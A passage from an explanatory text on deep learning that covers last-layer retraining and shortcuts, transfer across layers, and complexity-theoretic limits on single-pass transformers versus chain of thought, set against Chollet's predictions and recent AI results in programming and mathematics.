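Retraining the last layer works less well than these results suggest if nobody knows the shortcut. Some researchers had seen improvements even when the new training examples seemed as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gain came mainly from a better balance of groups in the new examples, and disappeared when the balance was the same as in the old ones. The network learns which feature to rely on from the balanced examples. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve results for the groups on which the network does worst, but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

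Reliance on texture is another limit of learned features. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 on repainted pictures raised its shape score from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The last layer could already draw on some information about shape, but most of the improvement required different features in earlier layers.

### Which layers transfer to a new task?

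If early layers detect edges and late layers detect the classes in the training data, the early ones should be easier to reuse. Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested this in 2014. They split ImageNet's classes in half and trained a network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first layers worked about as well as layers trained for the new classes, but performance fell as the researchers copied more layers. Dandi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that features become more specialised with depth.

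Specialisation only partly explained the drop. Performance also fell when Yosinski and colleagues froze some of the middle layers and retrained the later ones on the same classes. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another, and retraining did not fully restore the fit between them. But when the copied layers could keep training, the network did better than one trained from scratch.

Early layers can learn something useful even from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on new pictures with real ones. Under some settings the first stage helped, so the network had learned something about the pictures themselves. Under others it hurt, because the later layers had specialised too much in the first task. This agrees with the pattern Yosinski and colleagues found.

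However, which layers need to change depends on how the new data differ from the old. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later study by Lee and colleagues in which different kinds of change required retraining different groups of layers. Retraining the last layer is enough for the bird pictures but not for the repainted ones, so the earlier features were less general than their position would suggest. In language models, keeping as many layers as possible can also be a poor choice, because an intermediate layer usually gives more useful representations than the last one.

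A network's accuracy on its original task doesn't reliably predict how well its features transfer. Geirhos and colleagues reused two versions of ResNet-50 to locate objects in photographs. The version trained on ordinary ImageNet classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the one trained on repainted pictures only 60.2%. Yet they scored almost the same at locating objects, 70.7 and 70.6. A third version, trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones, scored 75.1 on the same task.

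### When learned features beat fixed ones

Features that adapt to the training data can also adapt to its noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin worked out when adapting is worth that risk in deep linear networks by comparing ridge regression on the features before and after the single gradient descent step described earlier. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights, which makes it less sensitive to noise but makes its predictions too small.

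In their data, every direction in the input has variance 1 except one, which has variance 1 + γ. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ², and ρ measures how far it depends on the special direction. With the same penalty, the learned features change the prediction in only one way:

prediction with learned features = c × prediction with fixed features, where c is at least 1.

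Suppose ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the signal in a direction of variance s. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% in a direction of variance 9 and 50% in one of variance 1. Multiplying both shares by c = 1.1 gives 99% and 55%. This almost fully restores the strong direction, while the weak one, where noise does more damage, is still shrunk by nearly half. Multiplying by c therefore helps if the target depends on the strong direction.

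The gain is certain when the ratio of signal to noise, ρ²/σ², lies within a range that depends on γ and on the number of examples per input dimension, ψ:

(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³].

With half as many examples as input dimensions, so that ψ = ½, the formula gives:

| Extra variance γ | Lower limit of ρ²/σ² | Upper limit of ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
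| 10 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 105 |

The stronger the special direction, the less signal the network needs. Below the lower limit, the learned features do worse than the fixed ones when the penalty is small. The upper limit is only where the proof stops, and learned features may still outperform the fixed ones beyond it.

Learned features never outperform fixed ones if all directions have the same variance or if the target does not depend on the special direction. In both cases, fixed features with the penalty λ equal to the noise variance σ² give the lowest error. With noisy targets, the gradient step can only raise the error above that minimum.

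One step in a linear network only rescales the prediction, which is a very limited kind of feature learning. A nonlinear network can build features that it did not start with, and this produces the much larger reductions in the training examples needed for hierarchical tasks. But good generalisation does not always require learned features. Zhang and colleagues found that kernel methods, whose features are fixed, could also fit small training datasets completely and still do well on new examples.

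## Does learning in layers limit what a network can do?

A network that relies on a shortcut fails when conditions change, even if it has also learned a better feature. In May 2017, Chollet argued in Keras' *The limitations of deep learning* that there is a much broader limit, because the mapping a network learns from input to output is reliable only where the training examples are dense. He derived this from his own description of deep learning, in which each layer applies a simple geometric transformation to the data and the whole network is a chain of these transformations. He compared it to uncrumpling a ball of paper, one movement at a time. Gradient descent needs slopes, so the mapping has to be smooth and continuous, and training fits it to the examples.

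Chollet concluded that deep learning models could not do anything that requires reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that adding layers would help only superficially. His example of an impossible task was turning a product manager's description of software into working code. He writes that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, which he calls local generalisation. People can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts, which he calls extreme generalisation.

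The argument combines premises about different things:

| Premise | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Every layer applies a continuous transformation | One pass through the network |
| The number of transformations is fixed | One pass through the network |
| The answer comes out after a single pass | How people use the network |
| The weights do not change after training | How people use the network |

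Continuity limits a network less than it seems to. The XOR network is continuous, yet it gives exactly the right answer for all four inputs. Its outputs between those inputs don't matter, because no input ever falls there. The same applies to text, which consists of separate symbols.

A chatbot also runs its network repeatedly, adding one token to the text after each pass and using the longer text as the next input. Choosing the token is a discontinuous step, since a token whose probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 can become the output. The next pass receives exactly that token, without the small numerical errors that came before the choice. Chollet recognised in 2017 that repetition matters, writing in Keras' *The future of deep learning* that recurrent networks are "a bit more than a mere geometric transformation".

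### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two positions. The task is to say where every cup ends up.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

A model that writes out every line only has to perform one swap at a time, using the previous line and the next instruction. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but no line is harder than the others.

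A model that answers immediately has to process all the swaps within its layers. It can merge swaps, so it doesn't need a layer for each one. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. The model can merge the last two swaps at the same time and then combine the two results, so four swaps take two rounds. Merging in pairs takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, while the number of layers is fixed.

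Some tasks of this kind have a shortcut. With two cups, the order of the swaps doesn't matter, and the cups have changed places if the number of swaps is odd. A few layers can count the swaps in a sequence of any length. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for five cups.

### What written steps add

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry problems require, makes this precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. Their gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold, much like McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. In the class NC¹, gates have two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Barrington's 1989 proof that combining rearrangements of five objects is complete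 for NC¹, which means that if fixed-depth threshold circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its number of layers is fixed and the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when it may first write intermediate steps and read them back:

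| Written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | Among other things, anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results rest on a construction in which a transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t steps of its own. In principle, a transformer can therefore carry out any efficient program if it writes enough steps. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal also choose the weights themselves, so they do not show that training would produce them. The number of steps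 can also be enormous, since a program that takes n³ steps on an input of n tokens needs a billion passes through the network for 1,000 tokens.

The limits on a single pass are less certain. They rule out tracking the five cups only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most researchers believe but nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. Other limits in their paper assume that L is smaller than P, or than the class NL.

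AI has since disproved a well-known conjecture in this field, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI announced the proof in October 2026 (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal do not rely on that hypothesis. For the cups, they rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which has apparently been neither proved nor disproved. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, listed it as open on 10 August 2026. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) described strong lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth two as a major open problem, and a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would have provided such bounds.

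The assumptions about L were also unproved. In *Applicative theories can count*, Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026) wrote in November that nobody knows whether NC¹ differs from the counting hierarchy, which contains both P and NL. Since NC¹ lies inside L, a proof that L is smaller than P or NL would have shown that they differ.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, we would lose this reason for thinking that one pass cannot track the cups, but the results on what written steps make possible would still hold. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that theories of this kind give only an upper limit on what transformers can do. A problem in TC⁰ may still be impossible for some transformers, or possible but hard to learn.

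Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without any such conjecture that transformers can solve more problems when they write more steps, and that going from n steps to n^1.01 is enough. They start from a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems given more time. Combined with known methods for simulating transformers on Turing machines and vice versa, this theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ steps than with n. Suppose that going from n to n^1.01 steps added nothing. Then padding inputs with meaningless symbols would show that going from n^1.01 to n^1.02 adds nothing either, and so on past n⁹, which contradicts the previous result. Their result doesn't cover fewer than n steps, so it leaves open whether a single pass can track the cups.

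### Do trained models need the steps?

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on problems like the one with the cups. In the hardest version, each input item was one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the model had to combine 8 to 128 items. Models that learned to write the running result after every item were always right. When the researchers erased what these models had written, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained to answer immediately were accurate only on short inputs, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. We would expect this pattern if the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass.

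They also tested open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the written reasoning before the final answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens did as much harm, but shuffling its sentences did none. This is weaker evidence, because finished reasoning usually contains the answer, so erasing the reasoning removes the answer too. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, either. But the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason at length write more steps without using more of their layers.

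Written steps also weaken the claim that networks generalise only near their training data. Five cups have 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a single step has only 1,200 cases, and a training set can easily cover them all. But there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 swaps, and almost none of these can appear in training. A model that handles each step by local generalisation, or even from memory, can solve sequences unlike any it has seen, as long as it keeps its place in the list.

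Errors still accumulate over many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy. For a new kind of problem, the model must also work out which steps to take.

### The predictions and the record

Programming, which Chollet had said was out of reach, is now one of the things AI models do best. The evaluator METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks of which a model can complete half. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

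Results in mathematics have departed even further from the prediction. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

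Like Chollet, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expected less of AI. He wrote in 2022 that it was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

None of this shows that a single pass can do more than the theory allows. A model that works on a programming task for hours runs its network a huge number of times, and it can test its code and try again. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician guided the approach and a proof checker could reject mistakes. Chollet's premises were about one pass, so they did not cover what these whole systems achieved.

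The research group Epoch AI found clearer limits when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

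This resembles Chollet's complaint that networks cope badly with novelty. But geometry is an unlikely explanation, because models built from the same kind of layers do very well on long tasks in mathematics and programming. A more plausible explanation is that proofs and programs can be checked automatically, which provides a clear signal for both training and repeated attempts. It is much harder to check whether someone has picked out the key finding of a study.

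### How Chollet's view has changed

The 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* repeats most of the geometric argument and adds that making models larger has not helped much. Language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their score on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, rose only from 0% to around 10% without extra reasoning at test time.

Chollet then writes, "In 2024, everything changed". He credits test-time adaptation, in which a system searches through possible reasoning steps or adjusts its weights while it works on a problem. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the puzzles using about $200 of computation per task, and 88% using over $20,000. Chollet writes that it was the first model to show "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", by which he means the ability to handle problems one has not prepared for.

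Chollet has therefore narrowed his claim without giving up the description behind it. The limits now apply to deep learning models "on their own", without adaptation at test time. He also has reservations about o3, which failed many puzzles that people find easy and seemed to him more like a supercomputer cracking a code. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to deal with new situations. By that definition, a model could prove famous theorems and still not be very intelligent, if it needed far more data and computation than a person would. What models have achieved refutes his 2017 prediction about reasoning and programming, but it doesn't settle whether they learn efficiently.

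One of his remaining examples shows how hard it is to derive a limit from geometry. The 2025 edition states that language models that don't pass the sum to a program add numbers such as 4357 and 8936 with only about 70% accuracy, because a fixed chain of continuous transformations is poorly suited to carrying digits. But a circuit of fixed depth can add numbers of any length, because all columns can work out their carries at the same time. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. If a network fails at addition, it must be because of what it learned or the limits of its particular design.

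A true description of a system's parts does not by itself show what the system cannot do. Each gate in a computer's processor combines a few bits, yet the computer can check a proof. Proving a limit requires showing that no choice of weights would let the network do the task in a stated number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal do this for a single pass, assuming an unproved conjecture. For most abilities nobody can prove such a limit, and Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

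By the same reasoning, a network's resemblance to a brain doesn't show that it can think. Mouse and human brains are made of similar cells, but only humans can learn algebra. Similarly, a network with random weights has the same layers as a trained one but none of its abilities.
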